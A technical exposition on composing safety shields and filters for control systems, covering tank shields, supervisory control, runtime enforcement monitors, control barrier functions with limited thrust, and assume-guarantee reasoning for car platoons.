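When two most permissive shields have no action in common, no controller can guarantee both rules, so no default could protect both tanks. A default can satisfy both rules only if the shields are stricter than necessary or if it uses equipment that the model leaves out, such as an emergency drain in tank X. If there is such a drain, the designer should add it to the model as an action so that the shields can account for it from the start.

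A priority order is more flexible than a fixed default. The composition starts with the actions that the most important shield permits, then applies each further shield only if doing so leaves at least one action. If the X shield comes first, tank X stays safe forever. The Y shield can still determine the pump setting when the X shield permits both settings. At (1, 0), for example, it can turn the pump on. Tank Y then stays safe for five steps, and no controller could keep both tanks safe for longer.

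A fixed default of 0 gives tank X the same protection only because the X shield permits 0 at every level. If the more important shield permitted different actions in different blocking states, it might not permit any one fixed action in all of them.

The last shield in a chain of correctors also has priority, because nothing can overwrite its output. The order of the chain sets this priority even if the designer never considered it, but writing down a priority order requires the designer to decide which accident is worse. If tank X holds acid and tank Y holds cooling water for a machine that can shut itself down, an accident at tank X is clearly worse, so its shield should have priority.

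Using priorities can also mean giving up a rule unnecessarily. Priorities take effect only when the shields already disagree, and by then it may be too late to make the earlier choice that would have prevented the conflict. Recomputing the winning region for all the rules together finds those earlier choices. Cano and colleagues do this for limits on speed, acceleration and higher derivatives by computing each further shield only within the states and actions that the previous limits left. For the pump, the same approach would leave no states, which would reveal the conflict before the plant is switched on.

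### A valve for the second tank

Suppose the engineer gives tank Y its own supply with a valve setting b, which is also 0 or 1, and the pump now feeds only tank X. The equations become x' = x + a and y' = y + b − 1. The limits and both shields stay the same, except that the Y shield now filters b.

At (3, 0), the X shield permits a = 0 and the Y shield permits b = 1. Choosing both keeps the plant at (3, 0) forever. All three conditions of the product theorem now hold, so the joint winning region contains all twelve states. The two masks together permit 35 of the 48 combinations of state and joint action, the same 35 that a single shield for the whole plant would permit.

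Shields can share a control without conflict. If the pump fed two tanks like tank X, both shields would permit turning it off at every level, and the composition would never block. Shields that share a control are compatible if they all permit some fixed action in every state. The X shield always permits 0 and the Y shield always permits 1, but there is no setting that both always permit.

### Systems that may stop

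The dead end at (3, 0) is dangerous only because tank Y keeps draining. If Y's users also waited whenever the controller gave no instruction, the plant could stay at (3, 0) forever with both tanks safe.

Supervisory control theory, a branch of control engineering surveyed by Ramadge and Wonham, allows this kind of waiting. Events that a supervisor cannot disable, such as a machine breakdown, are called uncontrollable. The theory describes a desired behaviour as a language K, which is a set of finite strings of events. K is prefix-closed if it contains every initial part of each of its strings. A prefix-closed K is controllable if, after any string in K, every uncontrollable event that the plant can produce leads to another string in K.

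Wonham and Ramadge's 1988 theory of modular control includes the classical result that the intersection of two prefix-closed controllable languages is also controllable. If an uncontrollable event can follow a string in both languages, the extended string also belongs to both, because each language is controllable. The intersection is also prefix-closed. The two component supervisors, working together, therefore enforce both requirements.

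In this theory, the tank rules are compatible. "On" and "off" are modelled as events that the supervisor can disable. One rule allows strings with at most three "on" events, and the other allows strings with at most two "off" events. Both languages are prefix-closed and controllable. Their intersection contains 34 strings, including the empty one, and the longest have five events. After five events, the supervisor disables both "on" and "off", so the plant waits.

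The mathematical difference is in which sets of enabled events are legitimate. In Ramadge and Wonham's theory, any set that contains all the uncontrollable events is legitimate, so the intersection of two legitimate sets is too. A pump that must be either off (0) or on (1) at every step has only three legitimate sets: {0}, {1} and {0, 1}. The intersection of {0} and {1} is empty, so intersecting two legitimate sets can produce one that isn't legitimate.

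For plants with tasks to complete, where blocking does matter, Ramadge and Wonham call two languages nonconflicting if every string that can be extended to a string in K₁, and also to a string in K₂, can be extended to one string in both. With Pref(K) for the set of all initial parts of strings in K, the condition is

Pref(K₁) ∩ Pref(K₂) = Pref(K₁ ∩ K₂).

Two prefix-closed languages are always nonconflicting, because any prefix that their strings share is itself in both languages. If the languages are nonconflicting, two supervisors that never block on their own do not block together. The survey also notes that, for a plant with m states and rules with n states each, checking the rules separately takes time proportional to nm, while combining them first takes time proportional to n²m.

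Avni and colleagues need a version of the nonconflicting condition for their turn-taking agents, with infinite paths in place of finished tasks. They call two objectives mutually safety-closed if every finite path that can be extended to satisfy each objective separately can also be extended to satisfy both together. They prove that, under this condition, the agents always have at least one safe action in common along the path.

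The tank rules violate the condition at the first state. An infinite run can satisfy the X rule by having at most three "on" steps, or the Y rule by having at most two "off" steps, but it cannot do both. Two ordinary limits on tank levels are therefore enough to break one of the assumptions that Avni and colleagues describe as mild. With more than two rules, checking them in pairs is also not enough. Suppose three shields permit {a, b}, {b, c} and {a, c} in some state. Any two of them share an action, but all three share none.

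When modular supervisors conflict, engineers can add another component to coordinate them. Hill, Tilbury and Lafortune give requirements for "coordinating filters" that make the combined control safe and nonblocking. Such a filter can help when the supervisors leave a safe way forward that the controller might miss, but it can't help with the pump, because there is no safe way forward.

### Machines that must respond at every step

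Enforcement monitors, the broader class of correcting filters, raise the same issue. In *Comparing Controlled System Synthesis and Suppression Enforcement*, Aceto, Cassar and colleagues identify controlled system synthesis as the static counterpart of monitors that suppress events, at least for safety properties. Bloem and colleagues point out that some earlier monitors halt a program about to break a rule, and others delay actions until they are known to be safe. Neither approach suits a machine that cannot pause, so whether suppression is acceptable depends on the machine.

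*Runtime enforcement of reactive systems using synchronous enforcers* (Pinisetty, Roop and colleagues, 2016) studies monitors for such machines. The monitor may change an event but must release exactly one event for every event it receives. A pacemaker that stopped whenever two rules disagreed would be useless. In one test, the monitor supervised a model of a pacemaker connected to a model of a faulty heart, and it increased the average computing time per step by about 12%.

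They prove that such a monitor exists for a safety property exactly when every state that does not yet violate the property has at least one next event that avoids a violation. In their counterexample, every first event is acceptable and every second event breaks the rule. The combined tank rule fails the test at (3, 0), although each tank's rule passes it alone. Their repair method treats every state with no safe next event as a violation, and repeats until no such states remain. On the tanks, it would remove every state except the starting one. Every event from there would then be a violation, so the method would report that the rule cannot be enforced.

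### What is known about order

*Compositional runtime enforcement revisited* (Pinisetty, Pradhan and colleagues, 2022) proves several results about the order of monitors in a chain. Each monitor releases the longest initial part of its input that satisfies its property and holds back the rest, in case later events make a longer part acceptable. It never replaces an event. If the property is a safety property, later events cannot repair a violation, so the monitor in effect cuts off the input just before the first violation.

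With these monitors, a chain of two gives the same output as a single monitor for both properties if the first enforces a safety property and the second enforces any regular property. The reverse order can fail. Suppose a valve may move at most three times, which is a safety property, and must end up closed, which is not. The controller proposes open, close, open, close. If the monitor for the limit comes first, it passes on open, close, open. The second monitor releases the first two moves and holds back the third, so the valve ends up closed. In the reverse order, the first monitor passes on all four moves and the limit monitor blocks the last, which leaves the valve open.

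The order does not matter when both properties are co-safety properties, such as "the pump has run at least once", which stay satisfied once they are satisfied. It also does not matter when both are safety properties, because whichever comes first meets the condition.

The paper proves that telling the second monitor which property the first one enforces, so that it can predict what will arrive, does not change the chain's output and so cannot repair a bad order. The parallel scheme that works for all regular properties does not depend on order, because both monitors read the original input. The scheme releases all of the input so far only when both monitors accept it.

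The result for two safety properties is consistent with the accidents that both orders caused at (3, 0), because the result allows the system to stop and the plant cannot. Given the tank rules, a chain of these monitors would release at most five pump settings and then nothing, in either order. The released sequence satisfies both rules, but the real tank Y would keep draining after the last setting. The theorem therefore does not support chaining correctors in a plant that must act at every step.

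Even a monitor that can delay events may fail when properties have time limits, because a deadline may pass while it waits. Shankar and Pinisetty (2023), in *Serial Compositional Runtime Enforcement of Safety Timed Properties*, show that chaining monitors for such safety properties does not work in general. They also show that chaining is safe when the timed automata that describe the properties meet certain structural conditions.

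## A craft pushed into a corner: constraints that share limited thrust

Giving tank Y its own valve ended the conflict over the pump because each rule then had its own control. A craft near two walls can also have a separate control for each wall, but the rules for the two walls can still conflict if both controls draw on the same engine. The craft moves continuously, so its shields take a different mathematical form.

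### Shields for continuous motion

Let x be the state of the system and u the control. The state changes at the rate

ẋ = f(x) + g(x)u,

where f describes the motion without any control and g describes the effect of the control. A control barrier function h gives each state a number, which is zero or positive in safe states and negative in unsafe ones. The controller must always choose u so that

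ḣ ≥ −αh,

where ḣ is the rate of change of h and the gain α is a positive constant. Far from the boundary, h is large and may fall quickly. At the boundary, h is zero and may not fall at all. In between, h can shrink no faster than e^(−αt), so it never becomes negative.

A function is a control barrier function only if every safe state has an available control that satisfies the inequality. *Robust Control Barrier-Value Functions for Safety-Critical Control* (2021) notes that the theory builds partly on viability theory, which studies the sets in which a controlled system can stay forever. The set where h ≥ 0 is one of these sets, and it corresponds to the region that a winning shield never lets the system leave, although it may be smaller than the full winning region.

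The usual filter, which *Representing Differential Inclusions as Monads* (2026) states with limits on the control, takes a proposed control u* and applies the nearest permitted one:

minimise ‖u − u*‖² over all available u with ḣ ≥ −αh.

Because ḣ depends linearly on u, this is a quadratic program whenever the limits on u are also linear. A round limit on u gives a slightly more general problem that computers can also solve quickly. The filter is a correcting shield that replaces an unsafe proposal with the nearest permitted control, whereas the earlier correcting shields used a fixed replacement.

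With several barriers, the program includes all their inequalities, so the permitted controls are the intersection of the sets each barrier permits. If no available control satisfies every inequality, the program has no solution and the filter blocks.

### Two walls and one engine

A craft must keep its coordinates x1 and x2 non-negative while wind pushes it towards both walls at a speed of 0.8:

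ẋ1 = u1 − 0.8

ẋ2 = u2 − 0.8

One engine supplies both components of the thrust, and its total thrust is at most 1, so u1² + u2² ≤ 1. The natural barriers are h1 = x1 and h2 = x2, which give the inequalities

u1 ≥ 0.8 − αx1 and u2 ≥ 0.8 − αx2.

Suppose α = 1, the craft is at (0.1, 2) and the pilot proposes a thrust of (−0.5, 0). The inequalities require u1 ≥ 0.7 and u2 ≥ −1.2, so the filter applies (0.7, 0). The craft still drifts towards the first wall, but at a speed of only 0.1, and it slows further as it gets closer.

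The craft can avoid either wall alone from any safe position, because a thrust of 0.8 away from the wall cancels the wind. In the corner it needs 0.8 away from both walls at once, which takes a total thrust of √(0.8² + 0.8²) ≈ 1.13, more than the engine can supply.

The craft cannot stay away from the corner either. The sum x1 + x2 changes at the rate u1 + u2 − 1.6. With a total thrust of 1, u1 + u2 is at most √2 ≈ 1.414, so x1 + x2 falls at a rate of at least 0.186 wherever the craft is. Starting from (1, 1), the craft hits a wall within about 10.8 seconds, whatever the controller does. Each wall has a safe region that covers every position on its safe side, but no joint safe set exists.

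If the limit of 1 applies to each axis separately, the thrust (0.8, 0.8) is available and keeps the craft still at any position. The filter also always has a solution, because neither inequality ever requires more than 0.8 from its axis.

In both versions, u1 affects only x1, u2 affects only x2, and each wall concerns only one coordinate. The versions differ in which pairs of thrusts the engine can deliver. The product theorem for the two rooms requires every combination of control entries to be possible. Separate axis limits meet this condition because the available thrusts form a square. A total limit gives a disc, which leaves out the corners of the square, and holding both walls requires a thrust near one of those corners.

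### Tuning the filter does not help

An engineer who sees the filter fail may try a different gain. Suppose the craft starts at (1, 1) and the pilot proposes no thrust. With α = 1, the filter begins to act when both coordinates reach 0.8 and slows the craft as it approaches the corner. After about 2.4 seconds, at roughly (0.093, 0.093), the two inequalities together require the engine's full thrust. An instant later they require more, so the program has no solution. By then, even the best use of the engine can delay the accident by only one second.

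Raising α to 10 makes the region where the filter has no solution ten times smaller in each direction. But it also lets the craft approach the walls much faster, so the filter fails after about 1.4 seconds, with at most a tenth of a second left. At the corner, both barriers are zero, so α multiplies zero and has no effect.

In *Feasibility and Explicit Safety Filters for Control Barrier Functions in Linear Systems*, Mousavi, Cohen and colleagues (2026) turn this observation into a test for linear systems with flat safety boundaries. When the allowed states form a bounded region with flat sides and the control limits are suitably box-shaped, the test only needs to examine the region's vertices. A large enough common gain makes the filter solvable everywhere unless some vertex has a conflict that the gain cannot affect.

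In one of their examples, an object's acceleration must stay between −2 and 2, but the original design allows a state that requires at least 2.6. They first excluded some combinations of position and speed from the allowed set. The filter then had a solution in every allowed state for any common gain of at least 7/19. Retuning can therefore help when barriers are badly chosen, but the craft has no smaller safe set to switch to.

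Merging the barriers does not help the craft either. *Composition of Control Barrier Functions With Differing Relative Degrees for Safety Under Input Constraints* (Rabiee and Hoagg, 2023) combines all the safety and control limits into a single barrier, using a smooth approximation of their minimum. With only one inequality, no conflict between constraints can arise, but the guarantee requires that the control can change the merged barrier everywhere on its boundary. No controller can save the craft, so at least one of the method's assumptions must fail for it.

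### Designing each barrier for part of the thrust

A designer can make the two axes independent again by dividing the thrust between them in advance. Any rectangle that fits inside the disc works, because the craft can produce every combination of thrusts in it. An equal split gives each axis 1/√2 ≈ 0.707. This is less than the 0.8 that each wall needs, so the designer can tell before any flight that the design fails.

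Breeden and Panagou (2022), in *Compositions of Multiple Control Barrier Functions Under Input Constraints*, generalise this idea to barriers that do not line up with the control axes. They consider systems in which the control changes velocity, and they allow limits on the control. Each barrier's inequality can be written as

dᵢ · u ≥ cᵢ,

where dᵢ is the direction of control that raises the barrier fastest and cᵢ depends on the state. Their method has two conditions:

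- The barriers are non-interfering: in every safe state, dᵢ · dⱼ ≥ 0 for every pair. The two directions are then at most 90 degrees apart, so a push that helps one barrier most never harms the other. (This differs from the non-interfering dynamics of the two rooms.)
- The designer computes each barrier as if the control had to come from a smaller set U′. This set must be small enough that adding perpendicular pushes from it always gives a control the real system can deliver.

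If each inequality can always be satisfied by a push from U′ in the direction dᵢ, then some available control satisfies all of them together. For two barriers, let w1 and w2 be the two pushes, with w1 at least as long as w2. The sum of w1 and the part of w2 perpendicular to w1 satisfies both inequalities. The added part does not affect the first inequality. In the second, w1 makes up for the omitted part of w2, because w1 is at least as long as w2 and does not push against the second barrier. The designer's choice of U′ ensures that this sum is available.

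When a barrier requires a push in some other direction, Breeden and Panagou use a stricter version of U′. If the barriers together exclude every unsafe state, the joint set in both versions is a viability domain, meaning that from every state in it some control keeps the system inside.

This argument about pushes also applies to the craft. When thrust is limited to a disc of radius 1, Breeden and Panagou give a smaller disc of radius 0.707 as a suitable U′, which again rules out both walls. When each axis has its own limit of 1, they give the diamond |u1| + |u2| ≤ 1, which contains the pushes (0.8, 0) and (0, 0.8), so the test passes.

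The conditions are sufficient but not necessary. If the wind were (−0.9, −0.4), holding position in the corner would take a thrust of about 0.985, which the engine can supply. The test with the smaller disc would still fail, because the first wall needs more than 0.707. Splitting the thrust unequally, with 0.9 for the first axis and 0.43 for the second, would work.

### Slanted walls and sharp corners

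Constraints can conflict even when each axis has its own acceleration limit. In an example from Breeden and Panagou, a craft flies straight towards a corner between two slanted walls, with acceleration on each axis limited to 1. To avoid one wall, it can brake and push sideways away from that wall. For walls that meet at about 106 degrees, this gives an effective deceleration of 1.75. If the designer uses this figure for both barriers, the craft may approach at a speed that would let it avoid either wall alone. But it cannot push sideways away from both walls at once, so it can only brake at 1, and the filter has no solution.

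The barriers cause the failure here, since a slower approach would have been safe. Breeden and Panagou recompute both barriers for a smaller diamond, assuming a deceleration of only about 0.83. The craft must then slow down earlier, and the joint set becomes a viability domain.

At a sharper corner, of about 77 degrees, the directions dᵢ are more than 90 degrees apart and the method no longer applies. Breeden and Panagou then add a third wall through the tip of the corner, at right angles to the craft's path. This wall rules out no positions that the other two allow, but its barrier limits how fast the craft can fly into the corner. That limit removes the states where the other two barriers conflict.

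They turn this repair into an algorithm. It checks for conflicts only in states where at least two barriers are zero, groups the conflicting states into clusters, and adds a new barrier to exclude one cluster at a time. It stops when no conflicts or no allowed states remain. If the final set is non-empty, it is a viability domain. Because the algorithm checks only the boundaries, the filter must be able to raise the gains elsewhere. For the windblown craft, a third barrier of the form x1 + x2 ≥ c would fail for every c, because the sum always falls.

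Breeden and Panagou tested the algorithm on a simulated rotating body with a sensitive instrument that must not point into either of two cones of directions. Each of the three torques has the same limit, and the angular velocity is limited too. They designed the barriers for the two cones using a ball of torques whose radius is 1/√3, or about 58%, of the limit on a single torque. They made the cones wide enough to overlap so that the instrument could approach both boundaries at once.

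The algorithm found two clusters of states in which no available torque satisfied both barriers. It excluded each with an additional cone and then found no further conflicts. The computation took 1,052 seconds, or 0.30 seconds with the states sampled ten times more coarsely. Coarser sampling is reliable only with a more cautious design, in which the barriers hold with enough margin to cover the states between samples.

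### Independent directions are not enough

Some compatibility results require no search. Cohen, Lavretsky and Ames (2025), in *Compatibility of Multiple Control Barrier Functions for Constrained Nonlinear Systems*, consider a system with m controls and m quantities that must each stay between a lower and an upper limit. The two limits on quantity i restrict the same combination of controls:

lowerᵢ(x) ≤ bᵢ(x) · u ≤ upperᵢ(x).

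Each interval is non-empty, because both limits use the same gains and the upper limit lies above the lower one. If the controls are unlimited, the controller can choose the m products bᵢ · u freely in every state where the directions b₁, …, bₘ are linearly independent, so it can satisfy all 2m inequalities there. Cohen and colleagues also prove that the filter's output does not jump as the state changes, which the safety proof needs, and they give a formula that replaces the quadratic program.

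In one simulation, a drone was sent to target points near the corners of its permitted region, where a horizontal and a vertical limit applied at the same time, and the drone stayed inside the region. The filter chose accelerations for a simplified model, and the drone's own controller tracked them, so safety also depended on the controller's tracking accuracy.

Cohen and colleagues state that their results do not cover limits on the controls, which matters for the craft. Its directions, (1, 0) and (0, 1), are independent, so the theorem correctly guarantees a solution when thrust is unlimited. In the corner, the filter would command (0.8, 0.8). If the engine scaled this down to its maximum thrust, about (0.707, 0.707), the craft would drift through both walls at a speed of 0.093.

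Mousavi and colleagues add the missing condition. They combine all the inequalities that share a direction into a single interval, and these intervals form a box of required values. The filter has a solution exactly when this box contains a value that the limited controls can produce. The designer can check each direction separately if the attainable values also form a box, but otherwise has to check the directions together. For the craft in the corner, both thrust components must be at least 0.8. The square of available thrusts contains such a point, but the disc doesn't.

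Their result also allows more limits than controls. In an aircraft simulation, the aileron and rudder had to keep roll rate, sideslip and sideways load within limits. Sideslip and load depend on the same direction of control, so the three pairs of limits reduce to two intervals. A filter that enforced only the roll rate and sideslip limits let the load reach 0.00975 g, above its limit of 0.008 g. A filter that enforced all three kept the load to 0.00771 g.

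### Checking barriers by computer

When a system lacks this structure, an engineer can check the barriers numerically before using them. Tan and Dimarogonas (2022), in *Compatibility checking of multiple control barrier functions for input constrained systems*, give a method that accepts any convex set of available controls, including a disc. For each state x, it computes a margin c(x), the largest amount by which a single available control can satisfy every inequality. If the margin is negative, the filter has no solution at x. In the corner, the craft's margin is −0.093 when total thrust is limited to 1, and 0.2 when each axis has its own limit.

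A positive margin at one state also covers nearby states, because the inequalities change only gradually. If u is the control that achieves the margin, the same control works throughout a cube of width

2c(x) / (L_A‖u‖ + L_b)

around x, where L_A and L_b are bounds on how fast the coefficients of the inequalities change. The algorithm covers the safe set with cubes and computes the margin at the centre of each. It accepts a cube if the guaranteed region covers it, divides it further if not, and stops if it finds a negative margin.

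Any definite answer is correct. If the available controls are bounded and the margin stays above some positive number everywhere, the algorithm always finishes. If the margin comes close to zero, the algorithm might keep dividing cubes forever. The engineer can prevent this by setting a minimum cube size, but the algorithm may then return a third answer, which only gives an upper bound on the margin that the barriers guarantee everywhere.

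Tan and Dimarogonas tested a two-dimensional system that must stay in the ring between two ellipses. With both controls limited to 3, the algorithm proved the barriers compatible in 169 seconds. With a limit of 2, it found a state with a margin of −0.36 in 23 seconds. In that state, the outer barrier's inequality falls short by 0.36 on its own, even with both controls at full strength, so the barriers are not in conflict with each other. A negative margin can therefore mean that one barrier is invalid for the given limits, and engineers should test each barrier separately before looking for a conflict.

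A negative margin also applies only to the chosen barriers and gains. The slanted walls had a joint safe set even though the first pair of barriers failed. Showing that no controller could save the windblown craft required the separate argument about x1 + x2.

The number of cubes grows exponentially with the number of state variables, so the method suits only small systems. Testing a few states takes much less computation but can miss a conflict. *From Vertices to Convex Hulls* (Mousavi, Tan and Ames, 2026) gives an example with one state variable and one control between 0 and 10. At x = 0, any control from 0 to 0.625 satisfies both inequalities, and at x = 3, any control from 3 to 7 does. But at x = 1.5, one inequality requires a control of at most 1.36 and the other requires at least 1.5.

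This happens because the effect of the control varies with x. They prove that checking the vertices of a region is enough when the effect is constant and the remaining terms of the inequalities are concave, meaning that on any line between two states, they lie on or above the straight-line average. A suitable control for any state inside is then a weighted average of the controls that work at the vertices. The craft meets these conditions, so for a square room with the two walls as sides, an engineer only needs to check the four corners.

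## A line of cars: dependence in one direction

The craft in the corner had one controller, which could account for both walls. Cars that follow one another have separate controllers, and sometimes only the car behind can prevent an accident. The shield of the car in front must then rely on the shield of the car behind. This is sound if the dependence runs in only one direction along the line.

Brorholt and colleagues study a platoon, a line of cars with adaptive cruise control. They number the cars from 1 at the back to n at the front. Agents control all the cars except the front one, which the environment controls. The state records each car's velocity vᵢ, between −10 and 20 metres per second, and the gap dᵢ between car i and car i + 1. Once a second, the agents and the environment choose an acceleration of −2, 0 or 2 m/s² for each car. The specification requires 0 < dᵢ < 200 metres for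 every gap. If a gap closes to 0, both cars stop and no longer respond to their controllers.

The natural division makes each agent responsible for the gap in front of it. Car i observes vᵢ, vᵢ₊₁ and dᵢ, and its local specification φᵢ is 0 < dᵢ < 200. Together, these local specifications are exactly the global one.

### The last car and the middle cars

Car 1 can keep its gap in range whatever car 2 does. Suppose both start at 20 m/s, 150 metres apart, and car 1 copies car 2's velocity with a delay of one second. It can always do so, because car 2's velocity changes by at most 2 m/s in a second. After the first second, the gap is always

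130 + (the distance car 2 covered in the last second).

That distance lies between −10 and 20 metres, so the gap stays between 120 and 150.

This leaves enough room even if car 2 hits car 3 and stops instantly. At 20 m/s, car 1 travels up to 20 metres before it can react and another 100 while braking, and the gap at that speed is close to 150 metres. If the cars were reversing at 10 m/s, the gap would grow by at most 35 metres.

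Car 2 has no such strategy for its own gap, because car 1 may hit it. Car 2 would then be stuck, and car 3 could reverse into it or drive away until the gap reached 200 metres. Brorholt and colleagues note that letting a car observe the gap behind it would not help. A driver who sees a car approaching fast from behind may be blocked by a stationary car in front.

The deletion procedure confirms this. It first removes the states in which car 2 is damaged, since car 3 can force an accident from them. It then removes every observation in which car 1 might be just behind car 2 and closing in, which covers every velocity of car 2 below 20 m/s. Car 1 cannot catch car 2 when car 2 is at the top speed of 20 m/s, but car 3 can force car 2 to slow down, so the procedure removes those observations too, leaving none.

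### Shields that see part of the state

To compute a shield for one car, the designer first has to translate a set of safe states into a set of safe observations. Write prjᵢ(s) for what agent i observes in state s. There are two ways to translate a set φ:

- The projection contains every observation that some state in φ produces.
- The restricted projection contains an observation o only if every state s with prjᵢ(s) = o belongs to φ.

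For example, let φ be the whole platoon's specification. The projection to car 1's observations contains every observation with d₁ between 0 and 200. The restricted projection is empty if there are more than two cars, because some gap further ahead may be out of range whatever car 1 observes. For φ₁, which involves only d₁, the two projections are the same. Local specifications work best when they involve only what their own agent can observe.

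The designer then computes agent i's shield in a projected game, which allows for any hidden state and any actions by the other agents. The resulting local shield is robust and works from partial information.

Brorholt and colleagues prove in Theorem 1 that if each agent has a local shield for the restricted projection of φᵢ and the combined shield exists, the combined masks keep the whole system in every φᵢ. This holds because, in any run that the masks permit from a state where every local shield can win, agent i's observations form a run of its projected game that its own shield permits. Each observation therefore lies in the restricted projection, so every state that could have produced it is in φᵢ. This last step fails with the ordinary projection, which is why the two agents with one bit each could reach (1,1) in the earlier example.

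The theorem assumes that the masks always share a possible joint action. This holds automatically when each agent's observation determines its available actions and, as in the robust-shield theorem, the agents can take their available actions in every combination. The first condition ensures that a mask cannot consist only of actions that the hidden part of the state rules out.

The building violated the second condition because its power supply could not heat both rooms at once. The platoon meets both conditions, since every car can always choose any of the three accelerations. Adalat and colleagues build the second condition into their model by defining the legal joint actions as the product of the agents' own lists of actions.

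### Promises in a fixed order

Theorem 1 does not apply to the middle cars, because they have no local shields to combine. But if car 1's shield already prevents it from hitting car 2, the designer can leave that collision out of car 2's model. Brorholt and colleagues generalize this idea into a procedure in which an agent's promise is the local specification that its shield enforces.

1. Compute a shield for agent 1 and its promise φ₁ in the original game, projected to what agent 1 observes.
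2. For each later agent i, take the most permissive shield for all the earlier promises φ₁, …, φᵢ₋₁, and remove from the original game every transition that this shield forbids. Project the remaining game to what agent i observes, and compute a shield for φᵢ there.

By their Theorem 2, if every agent obtains a shield in this way and the combined shield exists, the combined shield enforces all the promises. In the platoon, car 1 relies on nothing. Car 2 relies on car 1 not hitting it, car 3 relies on the promises of cars 1 and 2, and so on towards the front. Once a middle car is safe from being hit from behind, it can use the same copying strategy as car 1. Human drivers similarly watch the car ahead and trust the driver behind.

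The key step of the proof compares the game in which the designer computed agent i's shield with the running system. The most permissive shield for the earlier promises filters the game, while the earlier agents' local shields filter the running system. Suppose the proof has already shown that these local shields together enforce φ₁, …, φᵢ₋₁. They then form a winning shield for those promises, so the most permissive shield permits every action they permit. Every transition in the running system was therefore also in the designer's game, though the game may have had more.

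Removing transitions cannot create an unsafe run, so agent i's shield also enforces φᵢ in the running system. The proof starts with agent 1, which depends on no other agent, and adds each φᵢ to the established guarantees before moving on to agent i + 1.

Using the most permissive shield makes car 2's shield depend on car 1's promise but not on how car 1 keeps it. An engineer can therefore give car 1 a different shield for the same promise without recomputing car 2's. A shield for car 2 built around the copying strategy might fail as soon as car 1 drove differently.

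Computing the most permissive shield for many promises on the full state space would bring back the work that component shields are meant to avoid. Because a shield stays sound when transitions are removed, the designer can instead compute it in a simpler model that has extra transitions, as long as the model includes every transition of the running system. For a middle car, a model of that car and the car ahead is enough, provided it includes everything the car ahead might do.

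A badly chosen order cannot make the result unsafe, but it can leave an agent without a shield. If the designer started at the front of the platoon, car n − 1 would have to keep its gap without any guarantee from the car behind, and the procedure would fail at the first step.

### Promises without an order

Suppose one agent controls variable c, another controls variable d, and both variables should stay at 0. Each agent promises to keep its variable at 0 provided the other does. If both choose 1 at the same step, neither has broken its promise, because each promise applied only if the other variable was 0.

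Maier (2003), in *Compositional Circular Assume-Guarantee Rules Cannot Be Sound and Complete*, gives an even simpler counterexample. It has two systems that may do anything and a property that does not always hold. Each system guarantees the property if the property is assumed to hold. The circular rule would then imply that the two systems together always have the property, which is false.

*Conjoining Specifications* (Abadi and Lamport, 1995) points out that a component could use such a loophole only if it could predict that its environment was about to break the assumption. Real components cannot make this prediction themselves, but a designer can build it into a shield by mistake, so the loophole can still cause harm.

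Suppose cars 1 and 2 in the platoon each guarantee that the gap between them stays open. The designer computes each car's shield after removing the transitions that violate the other car's guarantee. A collision violates both guarantees, so neither model contains a collision between the two cars. Car 1's shield may then let it accelerate towards car 2, while car 2's shield lets it reverse towards car 1. The ordered rule avoids this by requiring car 1's shield to guarantee the gap first, in a model where collisions are still possible.

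### Relying only on the past

Abadi and Lamport close the loophole with a small change to the promises. For every n, if the environment satisfies the assumption through step n, the component must satisfy its guarantee through step n + 1.

Under this rule, the two agents can no longer both choose 1. No assumption can have been broken before step 1, so both variables must be 0 at that step. If both have been 0 through step n, each agent's assumption has held so far, so both must be 0 at step n + 1. By induction, they stay at 0 forever. Abadi and Lamport credit Misra and Chandy with the first theorem of this kind that they know of, published in 1981 for the safety properties of communicating processes.

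The argument works for safety because it needs a definite step at which the guarantee fails. Abadi and Lamport show how it can fail without such a step, using two processes that start at 0 and repeatedly copy each other's value. Each process guarantees that its value will eventually be 1 if the other's eventually is. Together they stay at 0 forever, and no particular step counts as the violation.

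Induction can also allow the cars to drive closer together. The copying strategy kept at least 120 metres between cars partly because car 2 might hit car 3 and stop dead. If car 1 could assume that car 2 never does this, a starting gap of 35 metres at 20 m/s would be enough, since the gap would stay between 5 and 35 metres. But car 2 already relies on car 1, so each would depend on the other and the ordered rule would not apply.

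To use induction, the designer computes each car's shield in a model where nothing hits the car from behind and the car ahead never stops dead. If any gap ever reached 0 or 200 metres, there would be a first moment when this happened. No car would have crashed before then, so every car would have moved as the models allow. But in the models, each shield keeps its own gap from reaching either limit, so no gap can ever reach one.

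Each shield in this argument still keeps its gap in range for every acceleration the car ahead might choose in the current second. It relies only on what the other cars have done so far. If an action is safe only because of what another agent does at the same step, induction over past behaviour is not enough, and Adalat and colleagues certify all the promises jointly instead.

Other methods also reason over time instead of fixing an order of components. *Modular Control Plane Verification via Temporal Invariants* (2022) checks computer networks using promises that mention time explicitly, so the engineer does not have to order the components. In *VACS* (2026), a shielding method for agents that exchange messages, each agent's shield assumes that the other agents obey their own shields. Induction over synchronised rounds justifies this assumption, but the guarantee does not cover agents that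 update at different times.

Maier proves a general limit on circular rules. To be sound, such a rule needs a side condition that excludes the cases where its conclusion is false. If an engineer can check that condition one component at a time, the rule must reject some systems for which its conclusion is true. To accept every correct system, the engineer has to examine some of the components together, which compositional methods try to avoid.

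### When there is no next step

In continuous time, a promise can fail without a first moment of failure. Belamfedel Alaoui and Saoud (2024), in *Contract-Based Design for Hybrid Dynamical Systems and Invariance Properties*, give an example with a single quantity x that starts at 0 and changes at the rate

ẋ = ∛w,

where w is an input. If w stays at 0, so does x. Now feed x back as its own input, so that ẋ = ∛x. One solution is x = 0, but another is x = (2t/3)^(3/2), which leaves 0 immediately. At time 0 the value is still 0, and at every later time it has already left. There is no moment at which the guarantee fails while the assumption still holds.

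Their repair, which corresponds to the extra step in discrete time, requires the component's output to satisfy its guarantee for some further period after the last moment at which the assumption is known to hold. They prove that feedback is then safe if the set of permitted outputs includes its boundary. When one component feeds another without feedback, ordinary conditional guarantees are enough, as in the ordered rule.

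A margin can supply the extra period. If an output changes continuously and stays within a set while the assumption holds, it needs some time to leave a slightly larger set. The feedback argument therefore works if the assumption still holds when the output is anywhere in the larger set. If the output can also jump, the margin must be larger than the largest possible jump.

### The cost of computing the shields

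Using separate shields cut the computation time for the reduced three-car platoon from 78 minutes to 3 seconds and made much longer platoons feasible. Brorholt and colleagues computed a local shield for the full range of 200 metres in 6.5 seconds. They reused it for all nine agents in a platoon of ten cars, changing only the variable names, because all the agents have the same kind of observations and the same promise.

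The difference comes from the number of states. With gaps in whole metres and velocities in steps of 2 m/s, the local problem of two cars and the gap between them has about 51,000 safe states, however long the platoon is. Three cars have about 162 million, and ten have more than 10³².

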